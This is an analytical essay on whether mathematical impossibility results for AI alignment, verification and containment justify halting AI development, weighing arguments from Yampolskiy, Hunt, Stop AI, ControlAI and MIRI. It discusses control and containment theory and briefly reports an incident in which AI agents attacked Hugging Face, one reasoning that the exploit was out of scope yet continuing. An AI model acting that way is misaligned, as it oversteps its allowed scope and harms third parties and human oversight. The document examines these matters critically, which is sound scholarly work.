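# Whether Impossibility Results for AI Alignment Justify Halting AI Development

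## The impossibility results and the argument for halting

An AI system is aligned if it does what its designers or users intend, or respects stated values. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that some questions about computation cannot be solved by any general method, and several researchers have now applied that knowledge to alignment. They conclude that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every AI system, whether it is aligned. Some researchers and campaigners argue that development of advanced AI must therefore stop. Others accept the same mathematics but favour continuing, or deny that it is relevant to real AI systems. Whether the mathematics supports a halt depends on what the theorems cover and on several premises that no theorem proves.

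### Alignment, verification and guarantees

Verification means establishing by proof, not only by testing, that a system has a stated property. Suppose the software in a hospital's tablet dispenser must never release more than eight painkillers to one patient in 24 hours. A nurse can test the dispenser by pressing the button a few hundred times in different patterns, which may expose a fault but leaves every other pattern untested. To verify the software, an engineer would read the code and prove that every route to the release mechanism passes through a counter that blocks the ninth tablet. The engineer then has a guarantee, which is a proof that the system satisfies a safety property in every case the property covers. This guarantee covers every sequence of button presses. It does not cover a patient forcing the cabinet open, or a doctor setting the limit at eight when it should have been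 four.

For an AI system, the property is harder to write down. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in listing instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as different things a system might be aligned with. Großmann argues that human values give no single, stable target because people disagree about them and revise them, sometimes under the influence of AI systems themselves. Proof is demanding even when the target is clear. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) points out that certainty that a machine satisfies a human desire requires a formal proof that starts from descriptions of the machine and the desire.

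### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The engineer verified one program, whereas the impossibility results concern a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, but people may still be able to answer it for many particular inputs.

The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm answers this correctly in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* illustrates the difficulty with a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem (the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2) and stops if it finds one. For over three centuries, no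 mathematician could tell whether such a program would ever stop, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem and thereby showed that it would not.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends the result from halting to program behaviour in general. Under the theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem applies to the outputs programs give for their inputs, not to how their code looks. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives an example of a question about code that an algorithm can easily decide, which is whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

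The dispenser example shows how a program's safety can depend on whether a computation halts. Suppose the dispenser's software also runs the Fermat search in the background and releases a ninth tablet if the search succeeds. Before Wiles, nobody could have known whether this dispenser was safe. A checker for all possible dispenser programs would have to solve every puzzle of this kind that a programmer could put in one, and Turing's result rules that out. No responsible manufacturer would sell such a dispenser. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether advanced systems resemble this dispenser or the ordinary one.

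Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, carry the theorem over to AI with three definitions:

- A model M takes an input i and returns an output o.
- A judge J looks at i and o and returns "true" if the output is acceptable and "false" if it is not. The model is aligned if J returns "true" for every input.
- A verifier V receives the code of M and the code of J and has to report whether M is aligned.

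By Rice's theorem, no V can correctly determine, for every model M, whether M does what J requires. This is the question of inner alignment. Melo and colleagues assume that a satisfactory J already exists, so their result does not address outer alignment, the task of writing one.

Intractability, like undecidability, can prevent verification. A question is intractable if an algorithm could answer it in principle but would need more time or memory than any real computer can provide. Melo and colleagues note that one can decide whether a simple neural network with fixed-length inputs is aligned by running J on every possible input. But a message of only forty characters, at eight bits each, already allows 2³²⁰ possibilities, or roughly 10⁹⁶. Gumbau Mezquita therefore uses "unverifiable" to cover both undecidable and intractable questions.

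Public argument often confuses three claims. "Impossible to align" means that nobody can build a system with the desired property. "Impossible to verify" means that nobody can prove a system has it. "Impossible to control" means that people cannot keep the power to direct, correct or stop a system, whatever its goals. Rice's theorem bears directly on verification. It cannot show that alignment is impossible, because it applies only to properties that some programs have. For example, a program that gives the same approved answer to every question is aligned by Melo and colleagues' definition, though it is nearly useless. A failure of alignment is also not a loss of control as long as somebody can still cut the power.

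### The argument in five steps

The argument for halting builds on these results and runs as follows.

1. No general procedure can verify alignment.
2. So nobody can guarantee that an advanced AI system is safe.
3. An advanced system without a guarantee carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
4. Nobody may take that risk.
5. So development must stop.

"Advanced" here means either a general system, which can do most intellectual tasks, or a superintelligence, which exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument does not cover narrow systems, which engineers build for a bounded task with bounded inputs and outputs. Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the same distinction. He regards a program that plays tic-tac-toe as fully controllable and safe, since a programmer can verify it from its source code. For superintelligence, he reaches something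 close to the argument's first four steps. He concludes that people can at best hope for "safer AI", which will never be 100% safe, and that this is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake.

Step 1 is a mathematical claim that holds for any definition that makes alignment a non-trivial property of what a program computes, as Melo and colleagues' definition does. Fox doubts that every trait people care about is such a property. Using his own formalism, he finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, such as being contained or moral, and he concludes that deciding such traits is not necessarily impossible. This conclusion does not provide a method for deciding them, but it does mean that anyone who invokes Rice's theorem needs to say exactly what "aligned" means.

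Step 2, the claim that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced system, does not follow from step 1 alone. Even if no single procedure can verify every system, each system may still be verifiable by some procedure. The argument therefore needs the further premise that advanced systems are among those that cannot be verified. Gumbau Mezquita builds this premise into his definition of a general system, which must be able to carry out any computation and to modify itself without limit. He then argues that no algorithm can certify in advance, for such systems as a class, that safety will survive the next modification. Yampolskiy instead studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons, correctly, that a solution for the hardest case would also work for the easier ones, but the easier cases may have solutions even if the hardest has none. He also predicts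 that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case. Step 2 is thus part mathematics and part empirical claim about the systems people will build.

Moving from "no guarantee" to "serious risk of catastrophe" requires empirical evidence, because a missing proof is a gap in what people know, whereas the risk depends on how the system behaves. Gumbau Mezquita states that his result does not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe. As evidence of danger, Großmann points to the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR classed the attack as a "misalignment incident". One agent noted in its recorded reasoning that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then cited the impossibility of the task and the conduct of other agents as grounds for continuing. Großmann also argues that even a tiny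 failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses, and that a system able to replicate itself could multiply a single failure. Rice's theorem does not help estimate how much any of this raises the probability of a catastrophe, as distinct from ordinary harm.

Step 4 is a moral premise that can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, no chance of catastrophe is permissible, however small. The size of the risk then doesn't matter, but the same rule would seem to forbid many other things people do. On the looser reading, the risk from advanced AI is too high for the benefits it might bring, or too high to impose on people who never agreed to it. This reading is easier to defend, but it depends on an estimate of the risk, which step 3 has to supply.

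The conclusion in step 5 combines a moral judgement with a practical one. It assumes that a halt would lower the risk and that no less drastic measure would be enough.

### Four responses

People respond to this argument in one of four ways. Supporters of a halt accept all five steps, and everyone else disputes at least one.

| Response | 1. No general procedure | 2. No guarantee for advanced systems | 3. Serious risk without a guarantee | 4. Nobody may take the risk | 5. Development must stop |
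|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Accepts | Accepts, at least for now | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Accept a limited risk | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects where the evidence of safety is good enough | Rejects as an absolute rule | Rejects |
| Build only verifiable systems | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts for unverified systems | Accepts for unverified systems | Accepts for unverified systems |
| Treat the proofs as irrelevant | Usually accepts, as pure mathematics | Denies that it follows from step 1 | Denies that it follows from step 2 | Takes no position | Denies that the proofs support it |

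Supporters of a halt may want a permanent one or a conditional one, which would end when a stated condition is met, such as proven safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that Großmann quotes, wants development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem. This position is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of step 2. If no advanced system can ever have a guarantee, a halt that waits for one would never end. If the condition can be met, step 2 describes only the present state of knowledge, and no theorem makes it permanent.

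Those who would accept a limited risk give up on guarantees and ask how large the residual risk is, meaning the chance of harm that remains after all safety measures have been applied. They usually rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use. Großmann is closest to this group, though he has reservations. He grants that many applications can do without perfect behaviour, but he warns that rare failures add up and wants continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society instead of reliance on a one-time certificate.

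Melo and colleagues argue for building only verifiable systems. Given the undecidability result, they think engineers should stop trying to check arbitrary models after the fact and instead assemble models from components and operations that already have proofs. They also describe a filter for any model that always halts: the judge J checks each output, and the system replaces any output J rejects with a harmless default. This provides a real guarantee, but only as good a one as J allows, and they concede that defining J is the main difficulty in practice.

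The fourth response accepts the theorems as true but considers them irrelevant to the case for halting. They concern arbitrary programs, while companies build particular ones, and knowing that a system lacks a proof of safety gives us very little information about how likely it is to do harm. Someone can hold this view and still be badly frightened by advanced AI. If they want a halt because of incidents like the Hugging Face attack, their argument doesn't depend on whether Rice's theorem applies. Großmann's work suggests another reason to give the proofs less weight. He argues that individually aligned systems can still cause harm together, through their effects on each other and on human institutions, so even a working verifier would leave much of the danger in place.

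## How the argument has been used in public

Several public calls to halt AI development draw on the work of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. He posted his paper on controllability as a preprint in 2020 and published it in a journal in 2022. Journalists and activists took up its conclusion, often pairing it with a stronger policy than he had proposed, and he has since moved towards their position. The largest campaigns against superintelligence ask for nearly as much as he now does, but their published arguments do not rely on his results.

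### Yampolskiy's paper

Yampolskiy argues that computer scientists normally show that a problem is not in a class of unsolvable problems before they put resources into it. He knows of nobody who has done this for controlling a superintelligence, so he places the burden of proof on those who think it can be done. He also draws on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who noticed that people call something impossible either because they can prove it from stated axioms or because they cannot see any way to do it. Yampolskiy wants a proof, though Yudkowsky admitted that he had only ever meant that he could see no way.

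He mixes proof with opinion. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a popular version of the preprint published in Daily Philosophy, he gives a short argument modelled on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). Suppose a machine follows every order literally, and its owner orders it to disobey. Obeying that order would mean disobeying, so the machine fails to follow an order whatever it does. The argument shows that no machine can carry out every order if self-contradictory orders are included. A taxi driver couldn't either, but can still follow a passenger's request to stop at the next corner.

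He also makes a more practical argument about a self-driving car whose passenger asks it to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under delegated control, the car takes the passenger to the gym without being asked, because a workout would do them good. Between these extremes, the car might pull over at the first safe place, or infer that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to a rest stop. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement guarantees both control and safety. That may be right, but most passengers would accept the rest stop, and the example gives no reason to think that this small loss of control leads to disaster.

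The journal article also quotes many other researchers, some of whom claim much less than a proof. Ben Goertzel, who works on general AI, very much doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a general system would stay close to its initial goal. Another researcher has an intuition that it is most likely impossible to prove anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems. Yampolskiy argues that a controller would have to be at least as intelligent as the system it controls, and would then need its own controller, in an endless series. His argument rests on an assumption about what control requires that does not follow from Rice's theorem.

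He writes that no safe design for a superintelligence exists, but his policy conclusions are mild. He says that "limited moratoriums" and "even partial bans on certain types of AI technology" should be considered, without saying which types or for how long. He calls his own results "limited" and insists that they give safety researchers no excuse to give up. He points out that mathematicians carried on after Kurt Gödel proved in the 1930s that some true statements of arithmetic cannot be proved from any given set of axioms. He wants more effort and funding for safety research, arguing that people can make AI safer in proportion to the work they put in. He also suggests building collections of powerful but narrow systems, which might together do much of what a general system would do while leaving people in partial control.

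Yampolskiy also quotes a harsher view from another writer, who compares an "ethically inadequate" superintelligence to a bomb that could destroy the planet and considers even planning to build such a system close to a crime against humanity.

### From moratoriums to a permanent ban

The journalist Claire Berlinski interviewed Yampolskiy the year after the article came out. Berlinski (2023) reported his view that the control problem is "inherently and formally insoluble", although he had tried to reassure her that he might be wrong. She said that she lacked the experience to judge and was trusting his intuitions, so she treated the result more as expert testimony than as mathematics. She also contrasted solving the control problem with stopping AI, which may be difficult but which nobody has shown to be formally impossible. Other advocates of a halt might well adopt this practical contrast.

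By early 2024, a stronger conclusion was circulating. The publisher Taylor & Francis announced Yampolskiy's book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* with a press release titled *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, which included his warning that nobody should develop AI without such a proof. Courthouse News opened its report on the book with a call for researchers, companies and governments to stop developing artificial intelligence, with no exception for narrow systems. The report quoted Yampolskiy on "an almost guaranteed event with the potential to cause an existential catastrophe". He had used almost the same sentence in Daily Philosophy, but there he was describing what would happen without an effective safety programme and did not ask for a ban.

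On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said, "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban." At a conference in Seoul the same year, he said nobody should build a superintelligence until people know how to control one, according to Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026). Since he believes they never will, this amounts to a ban, though he added that development could resume if somebody found a reliable method of control.

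The conditional version depends only on the claim that no method exists now, which hardly anyone disputes. Yampolskiy's case for a permanent ban depends on the strongest reading of his results, but his account of how he reached them is more cautious. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that he began his research believing control was achievable, then found that the components of a solution were "either known to be impossible or very likely to be impossible in practice". The second of these judgements is a forecast about engineering, which later work could overturn.

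In interviews, Roman Yampolskiy often compares a controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He told Info-Tech, a research and advisory firm, that people are asking for a "perpetual safety machine" and that the chance of building one is close to zero. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break the laws of thermodynamics, which have survived well over a century of testing, but no comparable law forbids a safe AI system. The comparison also assumes that safety means never making a mistake and that any single mistake could be fatal.

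Much of his position has stayed the same. He wants people to go on using narrow tools, such as those for protein folding, with as little regulation as possible. In Seoul he was not asking anyone to withdraw existing technology. He still puts the burden of proof on developers, who in his view must show that a product meets safety guarantees "under all circumstances". He cites cars, aircraft and medicines in support, but their makers don't meet that standard. Regulators approve a medicine when trials show that its benefits outweigh its risks, often with a list of known side effects. The comparison is a good argument for requiring evidence before release, but it does little to support requiring a guarantee.

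His policy position has clearly hardened, but his view of the theory could not harden as much because he had already written in 2022 that a controlled superintelligence cannot exist.

### Tamlyn Hunt's case for a global pause

Tamlyn Hunt, who works on philosophy and neuroscience at the University of California, Santa Barbara, presented the argument to general readers in the *Scientific American* opinion article "AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence". He wrote it in the winter of 2023–24, soon after OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023. Hunt expects AI to match human intelligence soon and then build smarter versions of itself, becoming superintelligent "essentially overnight", a moment he calls "foom".

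He takes from Yampolskiy's article the claim that the control problem has no solution, so any safeguard will be "only probabilistic, not airtight". He argues that this is unacceptable because a superintelligence would exploit any hole in its safeguards, however small. He concludes that the world should pause work on the largest new models, such as the then unreleased GPT-5, while it holds a collective debate on safety.

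Hunt's argument mistakenly treats a small probability of failure as a small gap that an intelligent system would look for. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that training has given a system harmless aims. The remaining 1% is the chance that they are wrong about the whole system. His warning applies in full if they are wrong, but if they are right, the system would not look for gaps, and greater intelligence does not make it more dangerous in the way he describes. One per cent may still be far too much to risk, but showing that requires an argument about how much risk is tolerable, which Hunt wanted to avoid.

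The overnight leap is a forecast too, and Hunt's evidence for it was weak. He suggested that reports about Q*, an OpenAI research project, might mean the leap had already begun, but no such leap followed.

Hunt also uses Yampolskiy's article to argue against its conclusion. Yampolskiy wanted more safety research, whereas Hunt thinks that work on "safer AI" only enables companies to keep building more powerful systems, in the belief that somebody will find a solution in time. This is a claim about how companies and governments behave, and it may be right, but he would need to show that development would slow down if safety research stopped.

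Hunt printed two replies to his argument. Jan Leike, whom he describes as OpenAI's head of AI safety, rejected the demand for perfection. Leike said that in the real world there is only "good enough" and "not good enough", and that the threshold depends on how the technology develops. Leike thus accepted that no guarantee is available but denied that one is necessary. This leaves open who sets the threshold and how anyone would know that a system had met it. When Hunt asked what would happen if foom came before any strong safeguards existed, Leike replied that Hunt already knew the answer. This sounds like an admission that the result would be terrible. If so, the two men differed mainly over how likely foom was.

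Yampolskiy agreed with Hunt that only probabilistic solutions are possible but thought them better than nothing. He guessed that safety research might raise the chance of an aligned and controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely, and Yampolskiy replied, "So you're telling me there's a chance." Either rise would double the chance, but the first would be worth an enormous research budget and the second would be worth nothing. Neither man explained where his figures came from. There would still be a 98% chance of failure on Yampolskiy's figures, so his reply supports safety research but doesn't weaken the case for a pause.

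The pause Hunt asks for fits badly with his premise. If the control problem has no solution, a debate will not produce one, so he should ask for a permanent halt.

### Stop AI and the figure of 99%

Stop AI, an American group that practises non-violent civil disobedience, asks for a permanent halt. In October 2024 it announced a sit-in at the gate of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Its press release put the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly what this reference calls a general system) would cause human extinction at above 99%. It gave as the reason that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI will never want something that leads to our extinction. That figure does not follow from the lack of a proof, and the same release cited expert estimates of 14–30%.

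In a commentary on the release, Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, called this step a leap in reasoning and gave two arguments to fill the gap. One is precautionary. Nobody can test a general system that does not exist yet, or accurately model how a self-modifying one would affect its surroundings over many years. Ellen argues that nobody should build such a system unless somebody can show that its long-term risk is below some small threshold. This is a reason not to build, but it does not provide an estimate of the risk.

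The number comes from an argument by Forrest Landry, who wrote a long book on metaphysics, which Ellen relays. Computer hardware can survive temperatures and chemicals that would kill people, and manufacturing it requires them. A general system able to maintain and reproduce its own hardware would no longer depend on human workers. As the machinery makes new parts and its software learns from new inputs, small variations appear. Those that make the surroundings better for the machinery last longer and spread, much as in natural selection. Landry holds that no control mechanism inside the machinery could detect and correct all of these effects, because the machinery and its surroundings are together far more complex than the mechanism. He concludes that, given enough time, conditions on Earth would come to suit the machines and kill the humans, whatever goals the designers had chosen.

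Readers of the commentary objected that failures do not usually pile up in this way. One pointed out that semiconductor factories do not accumulate faults until everyone inside is dead, because people and automated systems notice and fix errors. Ellen replied that a factory cannot stay open if it becomes too lethal, because it needs living workers and a human economy to support them. A self-maintaining AI system would not have that limit, and only its control mechanisms would keep it safe. The reply explains why factories are a poor comparison but does not show that the control mechanisms must fail.

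Another reader proposed dividing the system into several independent agents, so that if one went wrong, the others could contain it. Ellen doubted that the boundaries between agents would hold inside a connected network, or that the agents would fail independently. The reader gave up after more exchanges. Whether correction can keep pace with failure depends on the machinery, and neither side could measure that.

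Critics also accused Ellen of claiming to have a mathematical proof, which he denied. He said that Landry reasons in his own formal notation, and that he and his collaborators had stopped using the word "proof" because readers took it to mean mathematics. The researcher Anders Sandberg was working with Landry on a mathematical model of the problem, which would represent the AI system and its controls as simple functions. It would be used to study how far the controls can keep the system's outputs within bounds as the system grows more complex and scrambles its inputs more thoroughly. The model was not yet in mathematical notation when Ellen wrote. One critic expected it to yield a result like Rice's theorem, correct but only slightly relevant to real AI. So when Stop AI published its figure of 99%, the argument behind it was not in a form that other researchers could readily check.

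Some of the sharpest criticism came from people sympathetic to the cause. One reader, who respected the protesters, asked them to drop the figure because it would force natural allies in PauseAI, a movement that campaigns for a pause, to disown it publicly. Others worried that exaggerated claims would discredit the whole movement. Ellen did back down on the range of 14–30%. The 14% was the mean answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which counted permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. The 30% was the median in a smaller survey whose respondents had selected themselves. A critic added that the median in the larger survey was 5%.

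In a later written proposal, Stop AI argues that governments should never allow a general system because no experiment could show that it will stay safe forever. This reasoning does not rely on Rice's theorem or on anything else specific to computers. No experiment can show that a bridge will stay up forever either, and people build bridges because a collapse would not end the human race. The argument therefore depends entirely on the size of the possible loss.

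Stop AI's demands go well beyond general systems. It wants governments to destroy every model at or above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and eventually to forbid using more than 10¹² arithmetic operations to train any neural network. An ordinary laptop can perform that many in about a second, so the limit would rule out practically every neural network in use, including the narrow tools that Stop AI says it wants to allow. The group also wants a federal agency whose members must all believe that the control problem is impossible to solve, which would make them disinclined to recognize a solution if someone found one.

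### Campaigns that do not rely on a theorem

ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, campaigns for an international prohibition on superintelligence. The headline on its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, is an appeal to authority: "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". Miotti gave a fuller argument in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026, writing that governments should prohibit superintelligence because there is "no technical solution in sight" that would keep humans in control of it. Engineers grow AI systems from data instead of writing them line by line, and the results are opaque even to the people who build them. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside the models. He says research on control is falling further behind.

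Miotti refers to the "inherent unpredictability and uncontrollability" of these systems, a phrase that could have come from Yampolskiy, but he cites no impossibility result. He argues that even if "one brilliant scientist found a solution", another company or country might still rush ahead without using it, so governments would have to intervene anyway. A proof that control is possible would not remove that risk, but it would change what governments need to prohibit, since they could require developers to use the solution instead of banning superintelligence altogether.

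In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published in September 2026 on the website of the British radio station LBC, Miotti cited the recent resignation of an Anthropic engineer who said that people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also cited that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He dismissed the AI companies' own proposal to slow down, saying that a slower route to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Later that month, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Such warnings and incidents are evidence about risk, and they can be disputed like any other evidence, because experts can be wrong and a break-in by today's agents may be a poor guide to what a superintelligence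 would do.

MIRI's representatives argue in a similar way. In October 2025 its president, Nate Soares, appeared on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* They discussed the "alien drives" that emerge from training and the difficulty of predicting systems that are "grown" and not "crafted". Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told Clearer Thinking that abundance on a new scale might follow if people could build a superintelligence and steer it in the right way. He would have no reason to talk about the promise of steering if he thought he had a proof that it is impossible.

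Yudkowsky had argued against the idea of such a proof in 2008, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes at length. Yudkowsky wrote that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. He thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would solve it in time. This view gives MIRI a straightforward reason for the conditional halt it now wants, because a halt would give researchers more time to solve the problem.

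If mathematicians showed that Rice's theorem and related results have no bearing on real AI systems, Yampolskiy would lose much of his case for a permanent ban, and Hunt could no longer claim that the control problem is known to have no solution. Miotti's and Soares's arguments don't depend on these results, and an engineering breakthrough in alignment would weaken their arguments far more.

| Advocate | Result cited | Step supplied without proof | Policy asked for |
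|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, 2022 | Several impossibility results, alongside other researchers' opinions | Anything short of 100% safety is insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake | More safety research; limited moratoriums and partial bans to be considered |
| Yampolskiy, 2026 | His own finding that nobody can control a superintelligence | No method of control will ever exist, and a single slip could be fatal | Permanent ban on superintelligence, with narrow tools still allowed |
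| Hunt, in Scientific American | Yampolskiy's 2022 article | AI will leap to superintelligence almost overnight and exploit any hole in its safeguards | Global pause on frontier models during a debate on safety |
| Stop AI | No theorem; the limits of experiment and of mathematical modelling | Without a proof of safety, extinction is more than 99% likely | Permanent ban on general systems and destruction of existing general-purpose models |
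| Ellen and Landry | Landry's formal reasoning, with Yampolskiy's list of limits to control | Harmful effects will outrun every control mechanism | An end to the development of general systems |
| ControlAI | None | The experts' warnings are correct, and no solution will arrive in time | International prohibition of superintelligence |
| MIRI | None | Training produces alien drives that nobody yet knows how to correct | Halt until somebody solves alignment |

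## What the theorems rule out

Step 2 of the argument for halting moves from the failure of every general checker to the failure of every developer who tries to build a safe advanced system. An impossibility proof might support any of four different claims:

- A: No single procedure can correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe.
- B: Nobody can verify this particular program.
- C: No system is both general and safe.
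- D: No developer can find a system that is both general and safe, and know that it is.

The argument for halting requires claim C or D to be true. If C is true, there is no safe general system to build. If D is true, such systems may exist, but nobody can knowingly build one. Under claim A, developers can still choose systems that they can verify, because the lack of a method that works for every system doesn't mean that any particular system is unverifiable. Under claim B, they can still write a different program. B would support a halt only if it held for every general system, in which case it would amount to D.

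### Proving Rice's theorem

Suppose somebody offers a checker that reads the code of any program and always reports correctly whether the program could ever output something harmful. Pick one harmful output, such as the command that makes the hospital dispenser release a ninth tablet. Then take any program P and any input w, and write a new program Q with these instructions:

1. Ignore whatever input the user gives.
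2. Run P on w without outputting anything.
3. If that run ends, output the harmful command.

If P stops on w, Q outputs the harmful command. If P runs forever, Q never gets past its second instruction, so it outputs nothing and is harmless. So the checker's verdict on Q tells us whether P stops on w. An algorithm can write Q from P and w, so combining it with the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

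Gumbau Mezquita gives the general version in an appendix, covering any non-trivial property of what programs compute. If a program that outputs nothing has the property, Q finishes by running a program that lacks it; otherwise, Q finishes by running one that has it. Anyone who could tell whether Q has the property could again tell whether P stops.

The proof establishes only claim A. It shows that every proposed checker fails on at least one program, but that program may differ between checkers and may be one that nobody would want to run. Many versions of Q are easy to judge. For example, Q is harmful if P stops after one step and harmless if P is just an endless loop.

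Undecidability does not apply to the safety of a single program. Any given program is either harmless or not, so one of two trivial procedures, "always answer yes" or "always answer no", is correct for it. The difficulty is in proving which one is correct.

Gödel's incompleteness theorems support a limited form of claim B. For any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, one can write a program that lists everything the axioms imply and outputs the harmful command if it finds a contradiction. The program is harmless because the axioms are consistent, but proving it harmless requires proving that they are consistent, and Gödel showed that nobody can do this from those axioms alone. A mathematician who accepts stronger axioms may be able to prove their consistency. Gumbau Mezquita infers from Gödel's work that a verifier with fixed axioms will miss some safe systems. That is true,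 but it does not show that the verifier would miss the systems people want to build.

Claim C needs more premises still, because some programs, such as one that outputs nothing, are provably harmless. Generality doesn't supply the missing premise, even though a general system on Gumbau Mezquita's definition must be able to carry out any computation. An interpreter that runs whatever program its user supplies and then prints only the word "done" can carry out any computation, and it provably never prints anything harmful. A useful system would have to report its results. An interpreter that prints whatever the user's program produces is unsafe, because the user can give it a program that prints the harmful command, but neither this proof nor the one for the first interpreter needs Rice's theorem.

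### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known application of these ideas to AI concerns containment. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world as its input D and acts on the result. They assume that R can simulate any other program and that its language includes an operation, HarmHumans, that harms people in a finite time. Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs a given program on a given input and, if that run ends, carries out HarmHumans. No algorithm can decide for every R and D whether harm will follow, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

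The HaltHarm result is a version of claim A in which inputs vary as well as programs. No algorithm can tell which inputs would set off the harm. The result is not a case of claim B, even though HaltHarm is a single fixed program, because HaltHarm as a whole is easy to judge. It will harm people if it receives a program that stops, so nobody should switch it on.

The step from harm to containment depends on a demanding definition, under which a machine is containable only if some control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. A controller that blocks everything would prevent all harm, as would one that analyses each proposed action for a minute and blocks whatever it has not cleared, but neither meets the definition because both would block some harmless actions. The theorem therefore rules out containment without false alarms. False alarms may be a serious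 drawback, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that complete isolation would mean giving up the benefits of a superintelligence. But a theorem about perfect classification cannot show how much usefulness a cautious controller would have to give up.

Formal verification works for restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, but they think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change. If they are right, the theorem becomes much more relevant to the case for halting. However, this is their judgement about what such problems require and is not part of the proof.

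They illustrate how quickly prediction becomes hard with "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote the preprint, there were about 40 programs with only five internal states that no one had been able to prove run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state programs with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is undecidable, but people still solved these cases one by one with new methods.

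Alfonseca and colleagues also concede, importantly for the halting argument, that something can be safe in practice without a proof that it is safe. Nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app will not set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people open apps every day with good reason for confidence. Alfonseca and colleagues think it is not obvious whether the same "practical safety" is available for a superintelligence, and they write that "computability theory cannot answer this question".

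The peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a later version of the work, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). Its abstract changes "such containment" to "total containment", which describes the result more accurately. The Max Planck Society publicised the work under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which suggests claim D, but the text correctly reports that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI system would do harm. Within weeks, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk pointed out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems.

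### Finite machines

The undecidability proofs assume unlimited memory or inputs of unlimited length, and no physical computer has either. For a neural network with fixed-length inputs, the obstacle is therefore intractability, not undecidability, as long as "safe" has a computable definition. A network that takes 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰¹. A machine checking a billion billion of them per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶.

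Even with loops, a program's behaviour is decidable as long as memory is finite. A computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states. If it receives no new input and runs for more than 2ᴹ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Melo and colleagues observe that using this fact would require a much bigger computer to analyse the first one, and a bigger one still to analyse the second.

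Intractability results likewise apply only to methods that must work in every case. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. If its last operation limits every output to between 0 and 1, an engineer can prove, without testing a single picture, that it never outputs a probability of 3. Proofs of more interesting properties are much harder to find, but the number of possible inputs does not by itself show that no such proofs exist.

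Gumbau Mezquita rejects the appeal to finiteness. He accepts that exhaustive search can certify any one fixed, finite configuration, though he shows that the search can be intractable. But a system that rewrites itself may soon have a different configuration, so he wants a guarantee that covers all of them. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that certifying safety across all finite hardware configurations is undecidable.

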